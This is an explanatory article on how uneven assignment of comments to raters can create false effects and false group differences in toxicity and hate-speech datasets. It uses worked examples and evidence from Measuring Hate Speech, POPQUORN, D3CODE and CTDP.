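# Annotator-sampling artifacts in toxicity datasets and whether language models learn them

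## How toxicity datasets are labelled and what counts as a spurious correlation

A toxicity dataset is a collection of short texts, usually social media comments, with people's ratings of how toxic, hateful or offensive each text is. Companies and researchers use these datasets to train and test the classifiers that flag abuse online. Because a dataset can contain tens of thousands of comments, its builders split the work among hundreds or thousands of people, each of whom rates a small share. If the people who happened to rate one kind of text differ from those who rated the rest, the ratings can appear to show an effect of the text, or a reaction peculiar to some group, that does not exist. Such an effect is called an *annotator-sampling artifact*.

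An *item* is one text to rate. An *annotator*, or rater, is a person who rates items. A *batch* is a set of items that the same annotators receive together. A *surface feature* is a property you can count in the text, such as misspellings, length or slurs.

### What people rate, and who they are

Raters take "toxic", "hateful" and "offensive" to mean different things. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 300 crowd workers, 100 per word, what they look for when deciding whether one of these words applies to a comment. About 60% of the usable answers on "toxic" mentioned insults, compared with about 43% of those on "offensive". Roughly a tenth of the answers on "toxic" mentioned off-topic or unconstructive comments, and none of the answers on "hateful" did. Kumar and colleagues chose "toxic" for their main survey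 because people interpreted it most broadly.

Builders also differ in how much guidance they give. For POPQUORN, which contains Reddit comments, Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, simply asked how offensive each comment was, from 1 to 5. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, gave half their raters a definition of "extremely offensive language" and left the other half to their own notions. The most elaborate instrument belongs to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, had people answer ten questions about each comment, on matters such as insult, dehumanization and violence, and combined the answers into a continuous score that runs from supportive speech to calls for genocide. One of the ten is a direct question about hate speech, with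 three possible answers where the other questions have five. (*Rating the Raters* (2026), which describes this format, collects ratings of the same comments from language models, so the rater is no longer always a person.)

Most of the human raters are paid crowd workers. Kennedy and colleagues recruited theirs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid $7 for 26 comments, which took a median of 49 minutes. Kumar and colleagues also used Mechanical Turk and paid $1 for 20 comments. Pei and Jurgens used Prolific, a survey platform that can supply a sample that matches the US population in sex, age and race, and gave each person 50 comments.

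### Why datasets now keep every rating

The older practice was to merge an item's ratings into one *aggregated label*, by averaging or majority vote. Frenda et al., in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, describe this approach as still dominant and say it suppresses minority perspectives. Pei and Jurgens object that "annotators are not fungible." Merging toxicity ratings discards a lot of information, because raters disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments that Kumar and colleagues collected.

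Many dataset builders therefore now release *disaggregated labels*, which keep every annotator's rating. Researchers can then look for an *annotator-item interaction*, a difference between groups of annotators that depends on a feature of the item. For instance, older people might react more strongly than younger people to swearing but not to anything else. Hoeken, Alaçam and colleagues (2025), who study how people judge whether a word is hateful in context, complain that most researchers study the annotator and neglect the text and how the two interact.

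Disaggregated labels also help distinguish a mild comment from an ordinary comment rated by lenient annotators, and this use matters more for studying artifacts. The two comments look the same once an average replaces their individual ratings.

### A grid with mostly empty cells

The easiest way to picture disaggregated data is as a grid with a row for each annotator and a column for each item. Here is an invented one, with ratings from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic):

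| Annotator | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| B | 5 | 3 | – | – | – | – |
| C | – | – | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| D | – | – | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| E | – | 1 | – | – | 4 | 3 |
| F | – | – | – | – | 5 | 3 |

Each rating belongs to one row and one column, and neither is nested in the other the way pupils are nested in a school class. Statisticians call such data *cross-classified*, or *partially* cross-classified when some cells are empty, as 23 of the 36 are here.

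The empty cells make it hard to separate how toxic a comment is from how severe its annotators are. Item 1 has the joint highest average in the grid, 4.5, but only A and B rated it. They may be severe, or the comment may be nasty. The only evidence is item 2, which E rated lower than either of them did. C and D share no item with the other annotators, so we cannot tell from the grid whether items 3 and 4 are mild or C and D are lenient.

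Real datasets are far emptier than this. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four of them in *Who and What?*, and the table below gives the size of each after filtering. CTDP is their name for the corpus that Kumar and colleagues built. "Cells filled" is the number of ratings divided by the number of possible annotator-item pairs.

| Dataset | What people rated | Items | Annotators | Ratings | Ratings per item | Cells filled | What is known about the annotators |
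|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | Hate speech, 3 points | 3,556 | 1,385 | 17,693 | 5.0 | 0.36% | US crowd workers; race, gender, age, sexuality, religion, education, income, ideology, attitudes to hate speech |
| POPQUORN | Offensiveness, 5 points | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 | 8.7 | 3.3% | US sample balanced on sex, age and race; also politics, occupation, education |
| D3CODE | Offensiveness, 5 points | 4,402 | 4,309 | 139,379 | 31.7 | 0.73% | People in 21 countries; gender, age, country, perceived social status, moral values |
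| CTDP | Toxicity, 5 points | 97,489 | 10,958 | 221,087 | 2.3 | 0.02% | US crowd workers; gender, age, ethnicity, politics, importance of religion, LGBTQ+ and parent status, experience of harassment |

Four entries in the table differ from what Maurer and colleagues printed. They list 4.0 raters per item for Measuring Hate Speech and 4.7 for CTDP, but the table uses 5.0 and 2.3, calculated from their totals. They also describe CTDP as rated for offensiveness and D3CODE for toxicity, but the table follows the datasets' creators, who report the reverse.

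Maurer and colleagues' filtering cut Measuring Hate Speech far more than the other three datasets. They kept only items rated by at least three annotators, counting only annotators who had rated ten or more items. They also dropped people who had left personal questions unanswered or had given conflicting answers under one identifier. This left about 9% of the comments and 18% of the annotators in the public release of Measuring Hate Speech, which Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* lists as having 39,565 comments and 7,912 annotators. POPQUORN lost nothing, D3CODE kept 97% of its items and all its annotators, and CTDP kept 91% of its comments and 63% of its annotators.

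Datasets have few ratings per item mostly because ratings cost money. Kumar and colleagues ran a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments, and checked how soon the running average came within 10% of its final value. Two ratings were enough for 37% of the comments and five were enough for 78%, so they settled on five. That is a sensible compromise for estimating the average, but it is much less suitable for comparing groups. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) classifies 197 of POPQUORN's 262 offensiveness raters as racial majority and 65 as minority. At 8.7 ratings per comment, that leaves about two ratings from all minority groups combined. A pool of annotators can therefore match the population while the few who rate any one comment differ greatly from it. Among the four datasets, only D3CODE addresses this, and only for geography,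 because Davani and colleagues made sure that each item had at least three raters from each of eight world regions.

### Four explanations for the same kind of pattern

Misspelled comments might have unusual ratings, or one group of annotators might seem to rate them unusually. Either finding has at least four possible explanations, which call for different responses.

It helps to split the data into three steps. Somebody collected a text $x$, somebody assigned an annotator $a$ to it, and the annotator gave a rating $y$:

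$$P(x, a, y) = \underbrace{P(x)}_{\text{collection}} \; \underbrace{P(a \mid x)}_{\text{assignment}} \; \underbrace{P(y \mid x, a)}_{\text{rating}}$$

An **annotator-sampling artifact** is an apparent effect that arises from which annotators happened to be assigned which items. For example, retired and working people might react to misspellings in the same way. But if three retired people who never rate anything above a 2 happen to receive most of the badly misspelled comments, while the other retired people receive tidy ones, retired people will appear to find misspelled text mild. The effect would disappear if other retired people rated the same comments. Maurer and colleagues give this kind of explanation for an apparent link between Hindu annotators and non-standard text in Measuring Hate Speech.

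An **item-sampling artifact** comes from how the texts were collected, regardless of who rated them. If all the misspelled comments in a dataset came from a gaming forum in the middle of a feud, and all the correctly spelled ones from a gardening site, misspellings would correlate with high toxicity ratings. This correlation would persist however many new annotators rated the same comments, but not if new texts were collected.

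A **real group difference** arises when annotators rate the comments. Imagine that teenagers read "ur dead lol" as a joke between friends and give it a 1, while people over 60 read it as a threat and give it a 4. Both groups saw the same comments, and other teenagers and people over 60 would disagree in the same way. A dataset should preserve this difference, though it need not reflect a fixed trait of the people in either group. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), a study of race and ratings in the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, treats race-linked differences as differences in which cues go with higher ratings, rather than as stable properties of racial groups.

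**A prejudice that most annotators share** also enters at the rating step, but comparing groups of annotators won't reveal it. If nearly everyone in the pool, young and old, rated a harmless greeting in a regional dialect half a point more toxic than the same greeting in standard English, new annotators from the same pool would reproduce the result, and so would new greetings. Kennedy and colleagues point out that ratings can be highly reliable because several people agree on the same biased assessment.

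These can occur together. A dataset's misspelled comments might come from one hostile forum and also go to an unusual set of raters. Fixing how comments are assigned to raters would not fix the bias from drawing them from that forum.

### The dispute over "spurious"

Researchers often call artifacts of this kind "spurious correlations", and the phrase causes a surprising amount of confusion. In statistics a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, because it arose by coincidence or because some third factor drives both variables. Machine-learning researchers seldom mean that. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, went through 287 papers and found a causal definition in only about 4% of them. In 44% the complaint was that the correlation fails on new data, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it is harmful, and in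 18% that a human would not use it. (Some papers count more than once.)

In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) define an artifact as a feature that correlates with the label in $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution the training data came from, but not in $\mathcal{D}^*$, the ideal distribution for the intended task. One of their examples is a classifier that treats exclamation marks and the word "yo" as signs of a toxic tweet. Nobody can sample from $\mathcal{D}^*$ directly, so they suggest imagining well-trained annotators with all the relevant expertise, labelling texts drawn carefully from the population on which the model will be used.

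They also distinguish an artifact in the training data from a model's *reliance* on it. The data can contain a correlation that a given model doesn't exploit. A model relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes the model's output.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a much more radical position. In a language-understanding task, they argue, *every* correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious. Film reviews containing "amazing" do tend to be positive, but a competent reader knows that the word can appear under negation or in sarcasm, and would not decide on that word alone. With two labels, their ideal dataset therefore has

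$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every feature } x_i.$$

They then show how easily real data depart from this. Picture a collector who draws examples from the ideal distribution but, whenever "amazing" turns up in a negative review, throws the example back with probability $r$. Among the examples with "amazing" that survive, the share of positive ones is $1/(2-r)$. A mild bias of $r = 0.2$ gives 0.56. Collecting more data in the same way never brings this back to 0.5, and only makes the deviation easier to detect. The usual test statistic,

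$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}},$$

is about 1.1 with 100 examples, which is unremarkable, and about 11 with 10,000.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept part of this but reject the remedy it seems to imply, which is to balance datasets until no single word predicts the label. They argue that balancing single words is not enough. Take four training examples: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set is balanced. A model can still memorise the pairs, and it will then get "not very good" wrong because it has learned that "very good" is positive. Pairs could be balanced too, and then triples, but balancing every combination up to the length of the longest document leaves nothing to learn.

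Their last objection is that balancing is undesirable even where it is possible. Readers constantly rely on defaults when context is missing, and they are usually right to do so. If someone asks who the US president is, a sensible person names the current one, although the question could be about 2019 or a television series. Similarly, a slur with no context is decent evidence of abuse, even though people also quote and reclaim slurs.

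Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that a correlation between a feature and a label is necessary for spuriousness but not sufficient. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it, so only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense. Telling the two cases apart requires knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly argues that the label depends on many of the features that researchers call spurious, so a model would be wrong to ignore them.

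For annotator-sampling artifacts, the definition from Pezeshkpour and colleagues is the most useful, and "spurious" has that meaning from here on, with one addition. Their $\mathcal{D}^*$ is a distribution over labelled texts. To cover the problem at hand it has to include the annotators, so that the people come from the population whose judgement is wanted and any of them is equally likely to rate any text:

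$$\mathcal{D}^* = P^*(x)\, P^*(a)\, P(y \mid x, a).$$

A correlation is spurious if it appears in the data but not under this scheme. Both kinds of sampling artifact then count as spurious, but a real group difference does not. Anyone repairing a dataset needs this distinction. Gardner and colleagues' definition does not provide it, because it would make a correlation between slurs and toxicity ratings as spurious as one produced by three lenient retired annotators. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes a related distinction between correlations that are already spurious in the world and those induced by how a dataset was sampled. Artifacts of annotator assignment belong to the second group.

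Whether a prejudice that annotators share counts as a spurious correlation depends on whose labels set the standard. If the standard is ordinary annotators from the target population, the penalty on dialect greetings remains in $\mathcal{D}^*$ and is not spurious. It would be spurious if the standard were the well-trained experts whom Pezeshkpour and colleagues imagine, and those experts did not share the prejudice. The scheme above uses ordinary annotators because the question is whether the data correctly record their reactions. A classifier that learned the dialect penalty from such data would have learned something true about the raters, but it would still be unfair to the people who write in that dialect.

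## How a mismatch between raters and items creates a false effect

The main documented case of an annotator-sampling artifact comes from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Maurer and colleagues used a regression to find which properties of annotators and texts go with higher or lower hate speech ratings. Their filtered sample contained 17,693 ratings of 3,556 comments by 1,385 annotators. The regression included 677 possible effects and pulled weak and uncertain ones towards zero, leaving only 15 that were clearly different from zero. Eleven of these were properties of the text alone, such as the share of ethnic slurs, and one combined annotators' age with their political ideology. The other three were annotator-item interactions, including one that linked Hindu annotators to non-standard text.

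Maurer and colleagues measured "non-standard text" as the share of a comment's tokens (roughly, words) that software labelled X. The software labelled each token as a noun, a verb and so on, and used X for tokens that fit no standard part of speech, which covers slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters. One X token in a five-token comment gives a value of 20%, while three in a sixty-token comment give only 5%. The corpus includes comments as short as four characters, so the comments with the highest values are probably very short.

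Maurer and colleagues read the comments and ratings behind the interaction and attributed it to coincidence, rather than to a difference in how Hindu annotators react to text with many X tokens. Comments with many of these tokens happened to have more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful. This explanation is plausible, but it is based only on reading the data. They give no counts of the comments or annotators involved, and nobody collected new ratings of the same comments from other Hindu annotators.

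The sample must contain very few Hindu annotators. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) reports 37 in the public version of the corpus, or 0.46% of annotators, the fewest of any religion listed. Maurer and colleagues' filtering kept about 18% of all annotators. If it kept Hindu annotators at the same rate, six or seven remained. At the sample's average of 13 ratings each, they would have supplied about 80 of the 17,693 ratings, and only some of those would have been for comments with many X tokens. An apparent difference between a religious group and everyone else may therefore depend on a few dozen ratings at most.

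### How the corpus assigned comments to people

The builders of the corpus didn't give slang to Hindu annotators on purpose. They couldn't have done, because they asked people about their religion only after the rating was over. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, a longer account of the corpus, describe the procedure:

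1. They used two models to score each collected comment, one for how likely it was to mention an identity group and one for how hateful it was likely to be. They sorted the comments into five bins by these scores and drew most heavily from the bins likely to contain hateful or supportive speech.
2. They put the selected comments into groups of four, so that each group covered a range of predicted hatefulness.
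3. They allocated each group at random to four batches. A batch held 20 of these "original" comments, plus six reference comments that the researchers had picked by hand as clear examples of different levels of hatefulness.
4. Each worker received a random batch that nobody else had reserved or completed. If the worker didn't finish within ten hours, the batch went back into the pool.

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) report in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* that the project used IP addresses to restrict Mechanical Turk recruitment to people in the United States.

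Kennedy and colleagues use "batch" for the 26 comments that go to one worker, not for the set of original comments that several workers share. That set is the smaller group of four, because its comments are always assigned together.

Under this design, every worker sees comments from across the range of predicted hatefulness, so nobody looks strict merely because they received a batch of threats. The shared comments also link all the raters into one network, in which no two points are more than six steps apart, so the corpus has no isolated pairs like C and D in the invented grid above.

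But the design stratified only on predicted hatefulness and relevance to identity groups, so it did not balance misspellings or slang across raters of different religions. Random assignment balances such properties on average over many repetitions, but the project ran only once, and a single random draw can easily be lopsided for a very small group.

A small group of annotators is much more likely than a large one to rate too many comments of one kind by chance. Suppose that 5% of comments are rich in X tokens and that seven Hindu annotators rate 13 comments each. We would expect between four and five of their 91 ratings to be of such comments, and the chance of nine or more, about double the expected number, is roughly 4%. Christians make up about 42% of the annotators, which would be some 580 people and 7,500 ratings in the filtered sample. We would expect about 370 of those ratings to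 be of comments rich in X tokens, and the chance of double that number is effectively zero.

The 4% chance applies separately to each combination of a small group and a feature, so about four in a hundred such combinations would show a doubling through luck alone. Maurer and colleagues guard against this with a regression that shrinks uncertain effects, but a search through 677 effects still offers many opportunities for coincidence.

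### Why the mismatch changes the average label

Assigning items unevenly across raters creates a false effect when the raters who receive one kind of item are more lenient or stricter than the rest. If all raters have the same standards, the uneven assignment does no harm.

Let $\mu_i$ be the level of item $i$, meaning the average rating it would get if everyone in the pool rated it. Let $b_a$ be the baseline of annotator $a$, meaning how far above or below the pool's average that person tends to rate. A lenient annotator has a negative $b_a$. If nobody reacts to any item in an unusual way, each rating is

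$$y_{ia} = \mu_i + b_a + e_{ia},$$

where $e_{ia}$ is random noise. Now average the ratings that item $i$ actually received:

$$\bar{y}_i = \mu_i + \bar{b}_i + \bar{e}_i.$$

The item's average label is its own level plus the average baseline of its raters, plus some noise.

Suppose a researcher now asks whether a surface feature $x$, such as the share of misspelled words, predicts the average label. If the noise has nothing to do with $x$, the slope of the fitted line will on average be

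$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, \bar{y}_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_i)} = \underbrace{\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, \mu_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_i)}}_{\text{how the items differ}} + \underbrace{\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, \bar{b}_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_i)}}_{\text{how their raters differ}}.$$

The second term is the artifact. It is zero when the average baseline of an item's raters is unrelated to the feature. Otherwise the feature shows a false effect, even if no annotator noticed a misspelling. The first term may also be distorted, since it would include any item-sampling artifact.

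Here is an invented example. Most raters call 40% of items hateful, and a lenient group calls 20% hateful. Both rates stay the same whatever the text looks like. The lenient group supplies 5% of the ratings on ordinary items but 30% of the ratings on items rich in some feature. With 1,000 ratings of each kind of item, the counts are:

| | Ordinary items | Feature-rich items |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from most raters | 950 | 700 |
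| of which "hateful" (40%) | 380 | 280 |
| Ratings from the lenient group | 50 | 300 |
| of which "hateful" (20%) | 10 | 60 |
| **All "hateful" ratings** | **390 (39%)** | **340 (34%)** |

The feature appears to make text five percentage points less hateful, although it had no influence on anyone. The size of the false effect is simply the difference in the group's share of ratings multiplied by the difference in leniency:

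$$(0.30 - 0.05) \times (0.20 - 0.40) = -0.05.$$

The false effect requires both a lenient group of raters and an uneven assignment of items to that group. If the lenient group supplied 30% of the ratings on *all* items, the overall rate would fall to 34% everywhere and the feature would have no apparent effect. If the group had the same standards as everyone else, it could rate every feature-rich item without causing any distortion. So evidence that a dataset has a lenient group, or that one group rated more of the misspelled comments, is not enough on its own to establish a false effect.

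A mismatch can also hide a real effect. If the shares stay the same but the feature makes people call an item hateful five percentage points more often, the rates on feature-rich items become 45% and 25%. The overall rate on those items is $0.7 \times 45 + 0.3 \times 25 = 39\%$, the same as on ordinary items, so a researcher would conclude that the feature makes no difference.

Merging the ratings into one label doesn't remove the false effect, and a majority vote can make it larger. Suppose five people, drawn in the proportions above, rate each item independently. A majority would then call 30% of the ordinary items hateful and 22% of the feature-rich ones, so the gap grows from five points to eight. Real raters agree on many comments, so the actual figures would differ. A classifier trained on these majority labels would learn from data with a larger false effect than the individual ratings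 contain.

Collecting more ratings with the same imbalance does not help either. For the five-point gap, a simple test that treats every rating as independent gives a $z$ of about 2.3 with 1,000 ratings of each kind of item, and about 7.4 with 10,000. The same problem arises in Gardner and colleagues' example of film reviews. If the mismatch arose by chance, recruiting many *new* annotators at random would tend to reduce it, but asking the same people for more ratings of similar items might not.

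### From a false effect to a false group difference

The example so far produces a false effect of the text. The Hindu case is an interaction, in which a group appears to change its standards when the feature is present, while other people don't. This can happen if a few unusual members of a small group rate most of the group's feature-rich items.

Suppose a group has six members who rate 20 comments each. Two are lenient and call 10% of comments hateful. The other four call 40% hateful, like everyone outside the group. As before, the feature doesn't affect anyone's ratings. By chance, the two lenient members receive 20 of the group's 25 feature-rich comments.

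| | Feature-rich comments | Ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|
| Two lenient members | 2 of 20 "hateful" (10%) | 2 of 20 "hateful" (10%) |
| Four other members | 2 of 5 "hateful" (40%) | 30 of 75 "hateful" (40%) |
| **Whole group** | **4 of 25 (16%)** | **32 of 95 (34%)** |
| Everyone outside the group | 40% | 40% |

Each group member's row shows the same rate for feature-rich text and ordinary text. The group as a whole seems 18 points more tolerant of feature-rich text only because a different mix of members rated each kind. People outside the group treat the two alike, so a researcher might wrongly attribute the difference to the group's familiarity with slang.

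An unusual set of comments can have the same result as an unusual set of people. Suppose the feature-rich comments that the group rated were mostly harmless greetings, while those that other people rated were mostly insults. The group would call few of its comments hateful, and so would anyone else who rated the same greetings. If an analysis doesn't account for how mild those comments are, the group will again appear tolerant of non-standard text. To interpret the Hindu case, we need to know whether the non-Hindu raters of the same comments also called them not hateful, but Maurer and colleagues don't report this.

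Their regression partly guarded against both possibilities by giving each annotator and each comment a separate baseline, which should absorb much of an annotator's leniency or a comment's mildness. But it had to estimate each annotator's baseline from about a dozen ratings, and each comment's from even fewer. It pulls such uncertain estimates towards the average, so some of the leniency or mildness remains and can end up in the interaction. The regression also had no random slopes, so it couldn't account for members of the same group reacting differently to the feature. For example, if one Hindu annotator happened to find odd spelling funny, the regression would have treated that person's ratings as evidence about Hindus as a group.

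Small groups cause problems for other methods too. Giorgi and colleagues compare the members of a group with other annotators *on the same comments*, which sensibly avoids comparing people who saw different texts. They count pairs, so each rating from a member adds one pair for every non-member who rated that comment. The reference comments, which went to all workers, have between 500 and 1,200 ratings each according to Kennedy and colleagues, whereas an ordinary comment was meant to have four. One member's rating of a reference comment can therefore add several hundred pairs, while their rating of an ordinary comment adds about three. A large total number of pairs can come from very few people.

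I would be cautious, for example, about one of their results on annotators' sensitivity to hate against their own group.

Giorgi and colleagues report that Mormon annotators rate hate directed at Mormons considerably differently from other annotators, but their corpus has only 60 Mormon annotators. They warn that imbalances in the annotator population may influence the patterns they found.

### How raters and items become mismatched

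Chance is only one way for a mismatch to arise. The table lists five, with the evidence for each.

| Route | How it links raters to items | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | A random draw gives a small group an unusual set of items | Documented: Maurer and colleagues attribute the Hindu case to coincidence |
| Workers choosing tasks | People take, skip or abandon tasks because of the texts in them | Plausible: Kennedy and colleagues reassigned unfinished batches, but don't report who left them |
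| Assignment by language or region | Texts go to people who know the dialect, place or topic | Plausible in other datasets, but not how this corpus assigned comments |
| Shared batches | The same few people rate a whole set of items | Partly documented: Maurer and colleagues note that the raters of a batch don't mirror the pool |
| Filtering after collection | Removing raters or items changes who is left on each item | The filtering is documented, but not whether it caused a mismatch |

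On an open marketplace, workers can often look at a task before accepting it, or give up halfway. Suppose older workers tend to abandon tasks full of slang because they find them tiring, while younger workers finish them. Giorgi and colleagues found that teenagers and young adults generally call less text hateful than other annotators do, possibly because they are used to the language of social media. Slang would then look milder than it is because younger people rated more of it. In Measuring Hate Speech, workers couldn't pick their comments, but the ten-hour rule still let some of this happen, because a batch that one person found unpleasant could go to someone else.

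The risk of a false effect grows when a few workers do most of the rating, because their personal standards affect a large part of the dataset. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier warning by Geva and colleagues about such datasets. The Measuring Hate Speech dataset largely avoids this problem because its annotators average about 17 ratings each in the public data, with a standard deviation of only 3.8.

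A project might send comments in a regional dialect to raters from that region, or comments about a minority to members of that minority. This is reasonable, since these raters are more likely to understand the text. But each group then rates different items, and collecting more data in the same way won't separate the effect of the raters from the effect of the items.

In their identity study, Sachdeva and colleagues found that annotators were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments that targeted their own racial group, after controlling for how hateful the comments were. If a project sent comments about Black people to Black annotators and comments about white people to a general pool, the first set could receive higher ratings even if a common pool would have rated the two sets alike. Comparing the two sets would then be misleading, even though the annotators' reactions were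 real.

When the same people rate a whole set of items, their standards shift every item's average rating in the same direction. Suppose annotators' baselines have a standard deviation of half a point on a five-point scale, and 20 comments receive five ratings each. If 100 different people supply those 100 ratings, the average baseline for the set will typically be off by $0.5/\sqrt{100} = 0.05$ points. If the same five people rate all 20 comments, it will typically be off by $0.5/\sqrt{5} = 0.22$ points, because there are only five independent draws from the pool of annotators. If most of the misspelled comments happen to be in that set, the error will look like an effect of misspelling.

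The groups of four comments in Measuring Hate Speech are a mild version of this. They are small, and each covers a range of predicted hatefulness, so a group is unlikely to contain four similar comments. Still, four raters can't represent a diverse pool. Black annotators make up about a tenth of the public pool. If each comment had four raters drawn at random, about two thirds of the comments would have no Black rater, and about 98% would have no Hindu rater. A single Hindu rater would make up a quarter of a comment's panel, more than fifty times the group's share of the pool. Maurer and colleagues warn that many items and batches will only have raters from majority groups.

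A balanced assignment of raters to comments can become unbalanced when researchers filter the data after collecting it. Of the 11,143 people who rated comments for Measuring Hate Speech, 7,912 remain in the public release. If raters had been removed at random, only about a quarter of the comments would have kept all four of their planned raters.

Kennedy and colleagues removed people partly for *how they rated*, so the loss wasn't random. They excluded raters whose answers were much more erratic, or much more uniform, than their statistical model predicted. They also excluded raters who found an identity group in fewer than 20% of their comments, and those with extreme severity, the model's estimate of how strict or lenient a rater is. These are reasonable ways to catch careless workers, and the last rule should reduce the differences in leniency that artifacts depend on. But the first rule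 could also create a mismatch. For example, suppose strict and lenient raters are equally common among the raters of badly misspelled comments. If the strict ones struggle with the spelling and answer erratically, the rule might remove half of them, while the lenient ones answer more predictably and all stay. Lenient raters would then supply two thirds of the ratings on misspelled comments but still half of those on ordinary ones. With the earlier rates of 40% and 20%, this would produce a false effect of about three points.

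The questionnaire itself may be a less visible filter. If a worker saw no identity group in a comment, it skipped most of the remaining questions about that comment. Kennedy and colleagues expected workers to find a group in roughly 18 of their 26 comments, and the public data contain about 17 ratings per annotator. This similarity suggests that the release leaves out ratings where the worker saw no target. If so, whether a person counts as a rater of a comment depends on how that person read it. For a comment in slang or a foreign script, the data would leave out workers who couldn't make sense of it and keep only those who thought they understood it.

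Maurer and colleagues' filtering added to these problems by cutting the number of Hindu annotators from 37 to six or seven. This makes the group's average baseline about 2.4 times as uncertain, because uncertainty grows with the square root of the factor by which the group shrinks. A few unusual people can also dominate a group of seven much more easily than a group of 37. The link between Hindu annotators and non-standard text could therefore be a product of the filtering, and might be weaker or absent in the full corpus, which Maurer and colleagues did not analyse.

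## Checking who rated which items

It makes sense to count which people rated which comments before running a regression. For the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, counting takes minutes and would show how many Hindu annotators the apparent link with non-standard text is based on. Maurer and colleagues' regression on that corpus took more than ten days to run.

### Finding identifiers and rebuilding batches

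The counts need an identifier for every annotator and every item, and comparing groups also needs the annotators' characteristics. Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, describe four levels of detail at which builders publish ratings:

- one aggregated label per item
- the spread of labels for each item, such as 60% "toxic"
- every rating, with an anonymous identifier for the annotator
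- every rating, with information about the annotator as well

Only the last allows all the checks below, and it is uncommon. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half of its sample, report no annotator demographics. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes that researchers have released more data about annotators since 2024.

Batch identifiers are rarer still. None of the four datasets that Maurer and colleagues analysed has them, so they rebuilt the batches in CTDP by grouping comments that had exactly the same annotators. This works because Kumar and colleagues gave each batch of 20 comments to one group of five people. In the invented grid near the start, only C and D rated items 3 and 4, and only E and F rated items 5 and 6, so each pair looks like a batch. A and B rated both items 1 and 2, but E also rated item 2, so exact matching would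 separate them.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023, *GRASP*) describe D3CODE as sets of 35 items, with the same people rating every item in a set. But Davani and colleagues deleted every answer of "I do not understand this message", so items from one set can have different lists of raters. A researcher would therefore have to group items whose rater lists mostly overlap. In CTDP, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026, *Are we chasing ghosts?*) found a few comments with far more than five ratings, and one with 650, which they think is very likely a data error.

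### Counting people as well as ratings

The next step is to divide the items into levels by how much of the feature they have, before looking at the ratings, and then to count each group's ratings and distinct raters at each level.

Suppose a group makes up 2% of annotators, and each item has four raters drawn at random. The chance that an item has at least one rater from the group is

$$1 - 0.98^4 \approx 0.078.$$

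About 7.8% of items have a rater from the group. Of 200 feature-rich items, about 16 do, and nearly all of those have exactly one such rater. Any conclusion about how the group reacts to the feature therefore depends on about 16 ratings.

The number of people behind those ratings depends on the size of the dataset. If each annotator rates 20 items, a dataset of 1,000 items has 200 annotators, and the group's four members supply all 16 ratings. A dataset of 10,000 items has 2,000 annotators, 40 of them in the group, and about 13 of those 40 would rate at least one of the 200 feature-rich items. If the spread in people's baselines is half a point, as before, the average baseline behind the 16 ratings will typically be off by about 0.25 points with four people and 0.14 with 13.

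How evenly the annotators share the work also matters. If $s_a$ is the share of the ratings that annotator $a$ supplied, then $1/\sum_a s_a^2$ gives an effective number of annotators. If four annotators supply four ratings each, this number is 4. If one supplies ten and the others two each, it is 2.3.

When only a few members of a group rated the items, the data can't separate the group from those individuals, though the effect may still be real. Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz left out groups with fewer than 50 annotators, one of which had only two. It is sensible to set some cutoff, although the choice of 50 is arbitrary.

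Researchers often report the number of ratings when the number of annotators would be more informative. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos devised a score for how much membership in a group explains divided opinions about comments. Transgender annotators had the highest score in CTDP, and Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos treat this as strong support for their measure because the group is so small. But the score comes from 31 ratings, and Kumar and colleagues gave people 20 comments at a time, so two people could have supplied all 31.

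The count of people can be wrong. Some of the identifiers that Maurer and colleagues dropped for conflicting personal details may belong to people who had a birthday during the project, while others almost certainly belong to spammers. If these identifiers stay in the data, the same person can be counted in two religious groups.

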